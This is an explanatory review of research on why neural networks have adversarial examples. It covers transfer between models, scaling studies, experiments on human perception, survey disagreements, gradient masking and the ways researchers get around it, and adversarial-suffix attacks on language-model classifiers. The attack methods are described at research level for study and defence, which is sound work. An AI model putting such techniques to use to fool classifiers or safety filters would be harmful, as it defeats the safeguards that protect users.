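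The formula can also fail for a single image. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made an ImageNet network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can make an image seem much safer than it is.

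A second result holds for errors of any shape, not only those with a flat boundary. It concerns the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy image instead of from the clean one. A concentration argument like the one for the spheres shows that the median of this distance is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this maximum, and all five networks came close to it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors away from noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

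If the two kinds of error are linked, training against one should help with the other, and it mostly does. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, with large gains on noise and some kinds of blur, but it reduced accuracy on fog from 90.4% to 72.7%. Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore an easy but imperfect check on a claimed defence. For example, an adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity perturbations, apparently by pushing each pixel towards black or white, but its accuracy in strong Gaussian noise was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

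The median bound applies to any classifier, including a person who sometimes misreads noisy pictures, so people should also have errors close to noisy images. People made fewer errors in noise than the networks of 2019, which would put people's errors farther away. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that large networks trained on more data now surpass people on some kinds of noise. If those networks are still easier to attack than people, error rates in noise cannot explain the whole difference between them. The argument also does not explain why a network errs in noise at all. A boundary tilted towards the data, for example, would produce both errors in noise and adversarial examples.

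### Transfer between models

The noise argument predicts how far away an error is, but not whether two networks will make the same one. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network often work on another, which would rarely happen if adversarial examples were accidents of a single training run. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) recounts later experiments that extended this finding to other kinds of learning algorithm, such as decision trees, and showed that a perturbation optimised to fool five models is more likely to fool a sixth.

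Elsayed and colleagues optimised perturbations against ten convolutional networks at once, then tested them on two others, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the classes and the condition. When the researchers flipped the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the images, the two test networks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. A flipped perturbation is exactly as large as the original, so transfer depends on the particular pattern and its position in the image.

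Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made a larger comparison in *Defense That Attacks* to find out how adversarial training affects transfer. They assembled 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they made perturbations on four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones, using both versions of each. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness, and carries over part of each step's direction to the next. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, and the test set was 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked networks, so lower figures mean better transfer.

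| Network used to make the perturbation | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks did more damage than those from ordinary networks to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and most of all to other adversarially trained networks. These perturbations also transferred better in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. Perturbations from ordinary networks transferred well mainly between closely related networks, such as a small and a large DenseNet.

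The low figure of 13.16% is little evidence of how well the adversarially trained targets were defended, because they had trained with a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the one used against them. One target, EfficientNet-B7, fell to 11.84% under a direct PGD attack with a budget of 5/255. Comparing the two rows is more informative, since the targets, images and budget are the same in both.

Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to which parts of an image the networks use. In a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the parts of an animal should affect many networks, because they all use those parts. A few pictures are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the pattern in the table fits it. An adversarially trained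 network has learned not to use many non-robust features, so perturbations that alter only those features should have little effect on it. Ordinary networks also use robust features, so they remain vulnerable to perturbations that alter those features.

This complicates Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks share perturbations because they share non-robust features. The perturbations that transferred best here came from the networks that depend least on such features. Shared features may still be the reason, but they need not be non-robust. Transfer could also arise because networks trained on similar data develop similar interference between their represented features. A perturbation of 16/255 from an adversarially trained network may also change what the picture shows, in which case some of the "transfer" would be a reasonable response to a different image. Showing the perturbed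 images to people would help to separate these cases.

Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, the fault cannot belong to one design or one training run. It may still be limited to machines, since all of these networks learned to classify photographs from similar collections of labelled images.

### Scale

If networks are vulnerable because they are too small or have seen too few images, their robustness should improve as both grow. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and used seven image generators of differing quality. One of the formulas that they fitted to the results gives the loss $L$ as

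$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other symbols are constants from the fit, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last one, $E$, is the loss that remains however large they become.

With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so network size was not the only bottleneck. The previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

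The fitted curve also levels off, with robust accuracy predicted to stop near 90% even with unlimited perfect training images. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion. Measured results support the claim that scaling is inefficient, but the exact ceiling is much less certain.

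To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these images. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. A stricter test counted an image as valid only if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. By that test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

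The match between 90.46% and the ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unperturbed versions, which means they also misread more than a tenth of the unperturbed versions. Some of their errors therefore came from small, unclear photographs and not from the attack. The raters also knew the purpose of the study.

Still, the invalid images are the clearest evidence that some of the measured error is not unique to machines. But they explain only part of the gap. The raters still gave the original label for about 64% of the images that the network misclassified, or about 17% of the full test set. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

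Language models allow a comparison over a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to more than 11 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Unlike the usual threat model for images, theirs lets the attacker add a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. The string can look as odd as the attacker likes, but it should not change the correct answer. The strongest attack uses gradients to choose the tokens.

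Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In most of these tasks, the small and large models were about equally accurate on ordinary text, so accuracy did not predict robustness.

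Adversarial training helped at every size. On several tasks it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They also coped better than smaller models when the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, although no model coped reliably with a string at the beginning. So models of every size learned a defence partly specific to the attack used in training.

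Howe and colleagues then compared the computation used for attack and defence. At every model size they studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so larger models might eventually favour the defender, but that is an extrapolation from one kind of defence and mainly from classification tasks.

Newer studies of language models find a similar levelling off for changes that nobody has optimised to cause errors. *FLUKE* (2025) edited mathematical word problems and found that a score for the harm done by spelling changes fell from 10% to 2% between Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and stayed at 2% at 405 billion. For negation, the scores at the same three sizes were 22%, 17% and 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text split into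 tokens in unusual ways. On mathematical problems in several languages, the loss of accuracy fell from 21.09% to 16.21% as models grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, even though accuracy on normally split text barely changed. These results cannot replace tests against an attacker, who would look for the splits and spellings that a large model still gets wrong.

### Experiments on people

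Most researchers assume that people resist the perturbations that fool networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but immediately narrow this to the claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The difference matters because experimenters have no gradient to follow for human vision, so they have to use perturbations made for networks and measure whether these transfer to people.

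Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment to make transfer to people as likely as they could. They blurred the input to their ten networks as the eye does, with less detail away from the centre. They also allowed large perturbations, up to 32/255, which are visible but leave the subject of the picture clear to anyone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns that cut off further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

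People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the originals or on images with the perturbation turned upside down, although the second difference was only borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance in all three groups of images. A loss of picture quality would explain extra mistakes, but not this preference for the attacker's class.

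The large perturbation budget leaves some doubt about why people made mistakes. In a later version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for the flipped control. They accept that the perturbations may have hidden useful parts of some pictures. This would not as easily explain people's choices when they had to pick between two wrong classes.

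In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess what a machine would call an adversarial image, rather than whether the images fooled people. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people picked the machine's label well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines can use some of the same image features.

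Treating this as evidence of shared vulnerability has two problems. Many of the images were collages of features or patterns like television static rather than slightly altered photographs, so they fall outside the formal definition of an adversarial example. People can also guess that a computer will say "baseball" without seeing a baseball themselves. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with the computer was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of the agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial cues such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, the attack and the training data, agreement dropped almost to chance. The original result is therefore better evidence of people's ability to predict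 machines than of a fault in human vision.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure and used perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255, the range common in machine-learning research. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, they might see an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards a different wrong class, and choose which looked more like a cat. Both versions had the same obvious content, so only the perturbations could guide a consistent choice. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, the choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, even at the smallest budget. People's preference shifted accordingly when the question named the other class, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture.

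The effect on people was small. At a budget of 2/255, people in the omelette type of experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when naming what a single altered image showed, even at 16/255.

People and networks therefore respond to some of the same faint patterns but give them very different weight. This counts against the strongest reading of the feature explanation, in which non-robust features are invisible to people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the statistics of natural images rather than from a resemblance between networks and the brain. Their evidence is that people found perturbations from transformers more convincing than those from convolutional networks, although the design of transformers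 owes less to the visual system. The transformer perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects.

These experiments cannot settle how vulnerable people would be to a perturbation designed for them. Elsayed and colleagues considered two reasons why people with time to look are so hard to fool. Feedback connections in the brain, which standard image networks lack, may make human vision fundamentally more robust, or they may only make it different enough that attacks on networks do not transfer to people. In the second case, people could have adversarial examples of their own that nobody knows how to find.

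## Why the findings are hard to combine

Each kind of explanation has some solid evidence behind it, but the findings are hard to combine into a fuller account. Several surveys have tried to collect them, and they differ on where even a single hypothesis belongs.

### One hypothesis in several surveys

Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, in which the decision boundary lies at a shallow angle to the data manifold, makes a good test case.

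An early survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), groups the hypotheses by whether the cause is too little data, a model that isn't capable enough, or the lack of any robust model. It classes the finding that a linear boundary can lie too close to the manifold as a problem of model capability. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) covers eight hypotheses in rough order of publication. It gives boundary tilting its own heading and discusses non-robust features there as a similar idea. Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed non-robust features, had listed boundary tilting as a separate model in which overfitting causes adversarial examples.

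*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) sorts 77 papers, selected from more than 4,300 candidates, by the property of the data that each one studies, such as the number of samples, their dimensionality or the distance between classes. Boundary tilting has no obvious place in that scheme because it involves both the data's low-variance directions and the tilt of the classifier. *Adversarial examples, theory and evidence in computer vision* (Gurevicius, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, first divides theories into those about models and those about data, then divides them again by whether they concern decision boundaries, manifolds, dimensionality or something else. It puts boundary tilting under decision boundaries and non-robust features under manifolds.

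The surveys also disagree about what the boundary tilting hypothesis claims. Serban and colleagues present it as a challenge to the linearity explanation, whereas Gurevicius calls it an attempt to extend that explanation, citing a 2023 review by Han, Lin and colleagues, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. Both readings have some basis, because Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples but worked out their mathematics for linear classifiers.

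Other ideas have also changed in the retelling. Szegedy and colleagues compared their "pockets" to the rational numbers. The comparison works only because the rationals are dense, meaning that there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number. Li, Fan and colleagues repeat the comparison but write that the rationals are not dense, which removes the basis for it.

Gurevicius calls the research "very fragmented" and gives three reasons. Each new attack or defence comes with its own theory and hand-picked evidence from small models and datasets, there are no accepted tests or metrics, and researchers rarely address evidence that contradicts their theories. The claim about tests and metrics is too strong for defences, which researchers can compare on RobustBench, but no equivalent exists for testing proposed causes. Serban and colleagues add that researchers who write about deep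 networks seem unaware of earlier work on attacking machine learning, which goes back at least to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by altering emails.

These are informed impressions, and neither source supports them with a count of who cites whom. The split may reflect researchers' tools, with geometers studying toy manifolds, theorists studying random weights and experimenters comparing accuracy scores. This is also only an inference, but it would explain why so few studies test two kinds of explanation on the same network.

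### Words with several meanings

"Feature" has at least four meanings in this literature. Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function that turns an image into a number. Researchers who study the inside of networks use it for a direction in a network's activations that represents some property of the input. It can also mean a visible pattern, such as the feather texture of an ostrich. Xiong and colleagues often use it for a single input value, as when they describe the L0 norm as the number of features that an attacker changes.

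Something can be a feature in one of these senses but not in another. The average brightness of an image is a feature in the first sense even if no direction in the network tracks it, and a network may have a direction for "grass" that has no correlation with the label. One experiment might remove a pattern from the training images, while another deletes a direction from the activations. Both could be described as "removing a feature", but their results would not be comparable.

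The first meaning is also very broad, as Nakkiran objected. The output score of any accurate but vulnerable two-class classifier counts as a useful non-robust feature under this meaning, because the score predicts the label until an attack reverses it.

"Manifold" also has more than one meaning. Suppose that all the data lie on a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and that a linear classifier separates two classes on it. The data manifold has two dimensions, but the classifier's perceptual manifold for a class has all 3,072, because it contains everything far enough to one side of a flat boundary. An adversarial example may well lie off the data manifold, but if the classifier is confident in its mistake, the example lies on the perceptual manifold of the wrong class by definition. One explanation can therefore attribute adversarial examples to a manifold with too few dimensions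 and another to a manifold with too many, and both can be right.

Even the term "robustness" is ambiguous. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers use it to mean stability when the data distribution shifts, the ability to detect adversarial examples, or the ability to classify them correctly. A detector that rejects every perturbed image would be robust in the second sense without classifying any of them correctly.

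### Different questions

Some explanations that seem to compete answer different questions. Serban and colleagues conclude that the boundary tilting explanation does not refute the linearity explanation, because many small changes could add up through a nearly linear network and carry an image across a tilted boundary. On that reading, linearity explains why a small perturbation has a large effect on the score, and the tilt explains why a large effect in that direction changes the answer. Two further questions are why the same perturbation works on another network and why the problem persists after adversarial training.

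Disagreements can also arise when it is unclear whether a claim covers some adversarial examples or all of them. Serban and colleagues credit Gilmer and colleagues with refuting the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues' experiments with spheres found errors on the manifold, which refutes the claim that all adversarial examples lie off it but doesn't settle whether most adversarial examples for photographs do. Stutz and colleagues later found adversarial examples both on and off the manifold in the same datasets.

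Gurevicius identifies a similar mismatch in work on curved decision boundaries. Some of that work derives a network's robustness from the curvature of its boundary, but only for random or partly random noise. Conclusions about an attacker who chooses the worst direction need a separate argument.

### Different measurements

Studies that ask the same question often measure the answer differently. The most common case is the choice of norm. If an attacker may change each of $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$, the L2 length of the perturbation can reach

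$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} \epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d} .$$

For CIFAR-10 and the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, this gives an L2 length of 1.74, compared with an L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who changes values by 8/255 can change only 254 of them, about 8% of the image, within that L2 budget. But the L2 budget also lets the attacker change a single value by 16 times the L-infinity limit, so neither budget is stricter in every case. The relation between the norms also depends on image size. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of 12.2.

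The choice of norm can decide whether a feature counts as robust. In the earlier brightness example, with class averages of 0.51 and 0.49, the L-infinity budget was enough to reverse the feature on practically every image. The L2 budget lets an attacker shift the average by only 0.009, just short of the 0.01 needed to reach the midpoint. The feature's correlation with the label falls to 0.09 but stays positive, so brightness is robust under the standard L2 threat model but not under the standard L-infinity one.

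Converting between norms does not solve the problem. Gurevicius reports that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. A property that makes a network more robust in one norm may therefore help little in another, or even make the network less robust.

Xiong and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a model once the norm is fixed. One counts its errors within a fixed budget, and the other measures the distance from each image to its nearest error. These can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose the nearest error is at distance 0.4 for half of model A's images and 2.0 for the rest, and at 0.6 for all of model B's. With a budget of 0.5, A's robust accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%, but the average distance is 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B. A theorem about typical distances and an experiment that reports robust accuracy could therefore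 seem to conflict when both are correct.

The geometric quantities are even less standardised. Xiong and colleagues found no standard way to measure the separation between classes in a real dataset, and Gurevicius found no shared metrics for the spatial properties of decision boundaries. For example, Ren and colleagues computed a ratio of distances between and within classes from a network's activations, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues had earlier used a similar ratio for the images themselves.

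### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradient does not lead an attack to them. One form is the flat loss of a very confident network, which Croce and Hein corrected by rescaling the network's scores. Serban and colleagues describe another form, in which the loss curves so sharply near an image that the gradient there points in a misleading direction. A one-step attack then fails, but one that takes a random step first may succeed.

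A simple defence shows how masking can seem to confirm a theory. Suppose someone believes that adversarial perturbations work through fine details, and therefore rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before it reaches the network. The levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The gradient with respect to the original image is therefore zero almost everywhere, which leaves PGD stuck where it started. As a result, robust accuracy appears to rise sharply, as the theory predicts.

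Adversarial examples still exist after the rounding. If an attacker pushes every value by 8 steps in a chosen direction, about 47% of the values cross into the next level and change by 17 steps after rounding, so the average change is still 8 steps. The attacker can choose the directions by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. Serban and colleagues describe a general attack of this kind by Athalye and colleagues, which replaces any layer that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. They also rate seven defences that transform the input, including one that reduces colour depth, and give all seven the lowest of three grades for strength.

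The hypothesis that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images gained support in a similar way. It led researchers to build detectors, and these had some success, which seemed to support it. Serban and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner then developed attacks that easily evaded such detectors. The detectors had probably learned to recognise features produced by particular attacks, which other adversarial examples need not share.

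Some easy checks can reveal a faulty attack. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and perturbations computed on the network itself should usually work better than those transferred from another network. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn any image into any other, accuracy should fall to chance or below. When one of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault, and the experiment provides little evidence about the proposed cause.

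### Interventions that change several things at once

Testing a network with a strong attack can make researchers more confident that it has become robust, but doesn't show why. Adversarial training is the most reliable way to make a network robust, but it is one of the least informative about causes because it changes several things at once. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it weakens the network's reliance on non-robust features. It also changes the gradient, lowers the error rate in noise, seems to reduce the tilt of the boundary, and can change the dimension of the perceptual manifolds.

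Suppose that explanations $A$ and $B$ both predict that adversarial training will work, and call its success $E$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

If both explanations make the success equally likely, the middle fraction is 1 and the evidence favours neither. An informative experiment has to produce a result that only one of them predicts.

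Comparisons between architectures can also be confounded by differences in network size and training. Gurevicius describes a study by Naseer and colleagues in which vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks, apparently because they rely more on shape than on texture. Bai and colleagues then matched the two kinds of network for number of parameters, training data, length of training and data augmentation, and found similar robustness to adversarial perturbations. The original difference may have come from any of those four factors.

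The effects of individual data properties are also hard to isolate. Most of the papers that Xiong and colleagues surveyed study one property at a time, but reducing the number of dimensions also removes information that separates the classes. Any change in robustness could come from either the lower number of dimensions or the lost information.

Tanay and Griffin's account suggests that directions in which the data vary little cause much of the vulnerability. Serban and colleagues describe a more targeted test by Izmailov and colleagues, in which removing the input features with little variation barely improved robustness. Removing the features with low mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, made a significant difference. This is evidence that low variance doesn't fully describe the problem, although a classifier can tilt along a low-variance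 combination of features even if each feature varies a lot by itself.

Li, Fan and colleagues proposed a general rule for such experiments. A defence that works may not work for the reason its designers give, so researchers who want to show that a factor matters should also make it worse and check that robustness falls. This test would catch many false explanations, but it would not rule out a second factor that always changes along with the first.

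### Six possible causes under one attack

"Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples" is one of the few studies that test several explanations with a common method. Li, Fan and colleagues examined six hypotheses and measured both accuracy and confidence as they increased the strength of an FGSM attack.

| Suspected cause | What the researchers changed | Result under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Weight decay, on MNIST | Clear effect on confidence, no consistent effect on accuracy |
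| Class probabilities that must add up to 1 | Output layer and loss, on MNIST | Lower confidence without the constraint; accuracy higher under weak attacks and lower under strong ones |
| Both together | Final layer and loss | Higher accuracy under strong attacks |
| Hard training images | Removed these images from CIFAR-10 | Higher accuracy under attack, slightly lower on clean images |
| Number of classes | From 2 to 10 MNIST digits | Lower robustness with more classes |
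| Geometry of the classes | Three datasets with 11 classes each | Higher robustness where classes were farther apart relative to their spread |

To test the effect of hard images, the researchers trained ten shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that all ten misclassified. They then trained a deeper network without those images and compared it with one trained on the full set and, as a good control, one trained after randomly removing the same number of images. They propose that a network learns to connect all the regions of a class, and that isolated images make it form narrow "bridges" through uncertain areas, but they acknowledge that they never observed these bridges. The hard images also probably include mislabelled ones, so the result fits Nakkiran's account of wrong labels equally well.

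One test of how the number of classes affects robustness started with the digits 0 and 1 and added the others in order. Robustness fell as classes were added, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. But 0 and 1 are unusually easy to tell apart, while later digits include pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9, so the distance between classes changed along with their number. Xiong and colleagues report a seemingly opposite finding, that robustness can improve when a broad class such as "animal" is split into "cat" and "dog", which can make each class more compact. Adding new kinds of image and relabelling existing ones both increase the number of classes, but they need not have the same effect on robustness.

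The test of geometry followed their rule most closely. It compared ordinary photographs from 11 ImageNet categories with one dataset meant to be more favourable and one meant to be less favourable. In the less favourable dataset, the classes were 11 photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so two images of different classes could be nearly identical while two of the same class showed different scenes. In the more favourable one, each class consisted of images of random pixels from one of 11 brightness bands, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. A ResNet-50 trained on each dataset was most robust on the bands and least robust on the styles. Robustness fell when the researchers made the bands overlap.

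This is reasonable evidence that the spacing of classes affects robustness, but the bands make the task very easy. The average brightness of neighbouring bands differs by 24 steps, so a classifier that uses only the average would resist nearly every L-infinity perturbation of less than 12 steps. The three datasets also differ in content, texture and the kind of judgement they require. A generator that varied only the spacing would give a cleaner test, as Li, Fan and colleagues suggest.

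The larger problem is that Li, Fan and colleagues used FGSM, a weak one-step attack. They chose it because a strong attack might reduce every network's accuracy to nearly zero and hide the differences between them. That concern is valid, but differences that appear only under a weak attack may reflect how easily one step finds an error rather than how close the errors are. Using a strong attack to measure the distance to the nearest error would have avoided both problems, because two networks with 0% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget can still differ in that distance.

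Li, Fan and colleagues concluded that geometric factors tend to be more direct causes, while statistical factors magnify the effect, especially on confidence. Their experiments support this only as a hypothesis. Gurevicius still cites the study as showing that linear networks suffer more than probabilistic ones, but the two kinds of network also had different loss functions.

### Loss and gradients along the path of an attack

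In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used "geometry" to mean how the loss and its gradient behave along the path of a PGD attack. The title seems to bear directly on geometric explanations, but the experiment did not measure the data manifold, the shape of the decision boundary or the distance from an image to that boundary.

Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: normally, adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and adversarially with a budget of 0.2. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image:

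| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one attack, from a random start, on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The record for each step included the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and whether the network had misclassified the image yet.

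The main conclusion is that the loss does not reliably show how robust a network is, but the apparent conflict between loss and accuracy comes from comparing two threat models with different attack budgets. After 20 steps of an attack with a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% were measured with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, their accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so the measurements agree when the budget is the same.

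The gradient results don't support the paper's summary either. The abstract describes the patterns of gradient similarity in the adversarially trained networks as alike, but at the first step the average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the other. The difference does suggest a narrower and more useful finding, that a network can be robust without steady gradients.

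Durgule found that the number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks best. An image that survives all 20 steps also counts towards robust accuracy against that attack, so this measure partly repeats the score it is supposed to explain. It should also separate the adversarially trained networks only modestly at a budget of 0.1, because dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy suggests that about 85% of the correctly classified images survived in one network and 89% in the other.

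The clearest result is that robustness depends heavily on the attacker's budget. When the budget doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the accuracy of the network trained at 0.1 fell from about 73% to 8%. Even this result comes from one small network design and one dataset. The experiment also didn't use AutoAttack, but stronger attacks could only lower the 8% further. It is not evidence against explanations based on manifolds or tilted boundaries, because it measured neither.

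## What a unified account would have to explain

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists six facts that a complete account of adversarial examples has to explain. Practically all neural networks have adversarial examples, the perturbations look like noise, and they transfer between models. Adversarial training is difficult, but the networks it produces are easier to interpret. A network trained on mislabelled attack images learns the correct classes. Gorton and Lewis use the list to argue for one cause, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, but the list is an equally good test of other proposed causes.

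A unified account would also have to explain why some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, why larger networks and datasets improve robustness only slowly, and why people respond weakly to perturbations made for networks. It would also have to cover language models, which are vulnerable even though their inputs are sequences of tokens, which don't fit the usual definition of adversarial examples.

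An explanation based on distances between images needs a substitute for distance before it can apply to text. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a token can only be replaced with a different token, and a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer. Threat models for text therefore limit which tokens an attacker may add or replace, but an attacker who can add ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 still has about $10^{47}$ possible strings to choose from.

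A unified account should explain both why adversarial examples exist so close to natural inputs and why following the gradient finds them so easily. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines the escape energy $\phi(x)$ of an input as the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary along an allowed path. The share of inputs with $\phi(x) \leq \epsilon$ is a property of the classifier, but measured robust accuracy also depends on whether the attack finds such paths.

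Recent experiments have confirmed two of the six facts. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made for one ResNet-18 reproduced 82% to 91% of its errors on four other ResNets. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-data experiment on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% with the next class as the target, about ten points below the original result for that target.

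| Fact | Measurement | Kinds of explanation that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples exist | RobustBench: an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy | All four |
| Perturbations look like noise | Shamir and colleagues: the on-manifold part causes 2% to 8% of the effect on the scores | Data shape |
| Perturbations transfer | *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*: 82% to 91% of errors carry over | Features; data shape, if boundaries tilt alike |
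| Adversarial training is difficult | Bunzel: clean accuracy falls by 7.59 points on average | Features, architecture and data shape, for different reasons |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Gradients follow visible parts of the image | Features and data shape |
| Mislabelled attacks teach the correct classes | Crawford and colleagues: 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy | Features |
| Some examples lie on the manifold | Shamir and colleagues: on-manifold attacks must go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far | Data shape (concentration) |
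| Scale helps slowly | Bartoldson and colleagues: predicted plateau near 90% | Architecture predicts the help, but not the plateau |
| People respond weakly | Veerabadran and colleagues: 52% choose the predicted image at 2/255, against 50% by chance | Features, in part |
| Language models are vulnerable | Howe and colleagues: attacks succeed over 90% of the time on several tasks | None without adaptation |

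Most of these predictions are only qualitative. For example, the feature explanation implies that perturbations should transfer but does not predict how often. The difficulty of adversarial training and the interpretability of robust networks need a closer look because several mechanisms could produce each.

### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can produce a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. In their example, an input with label $y = \pm 1$ consists of $d+1$ measurements:

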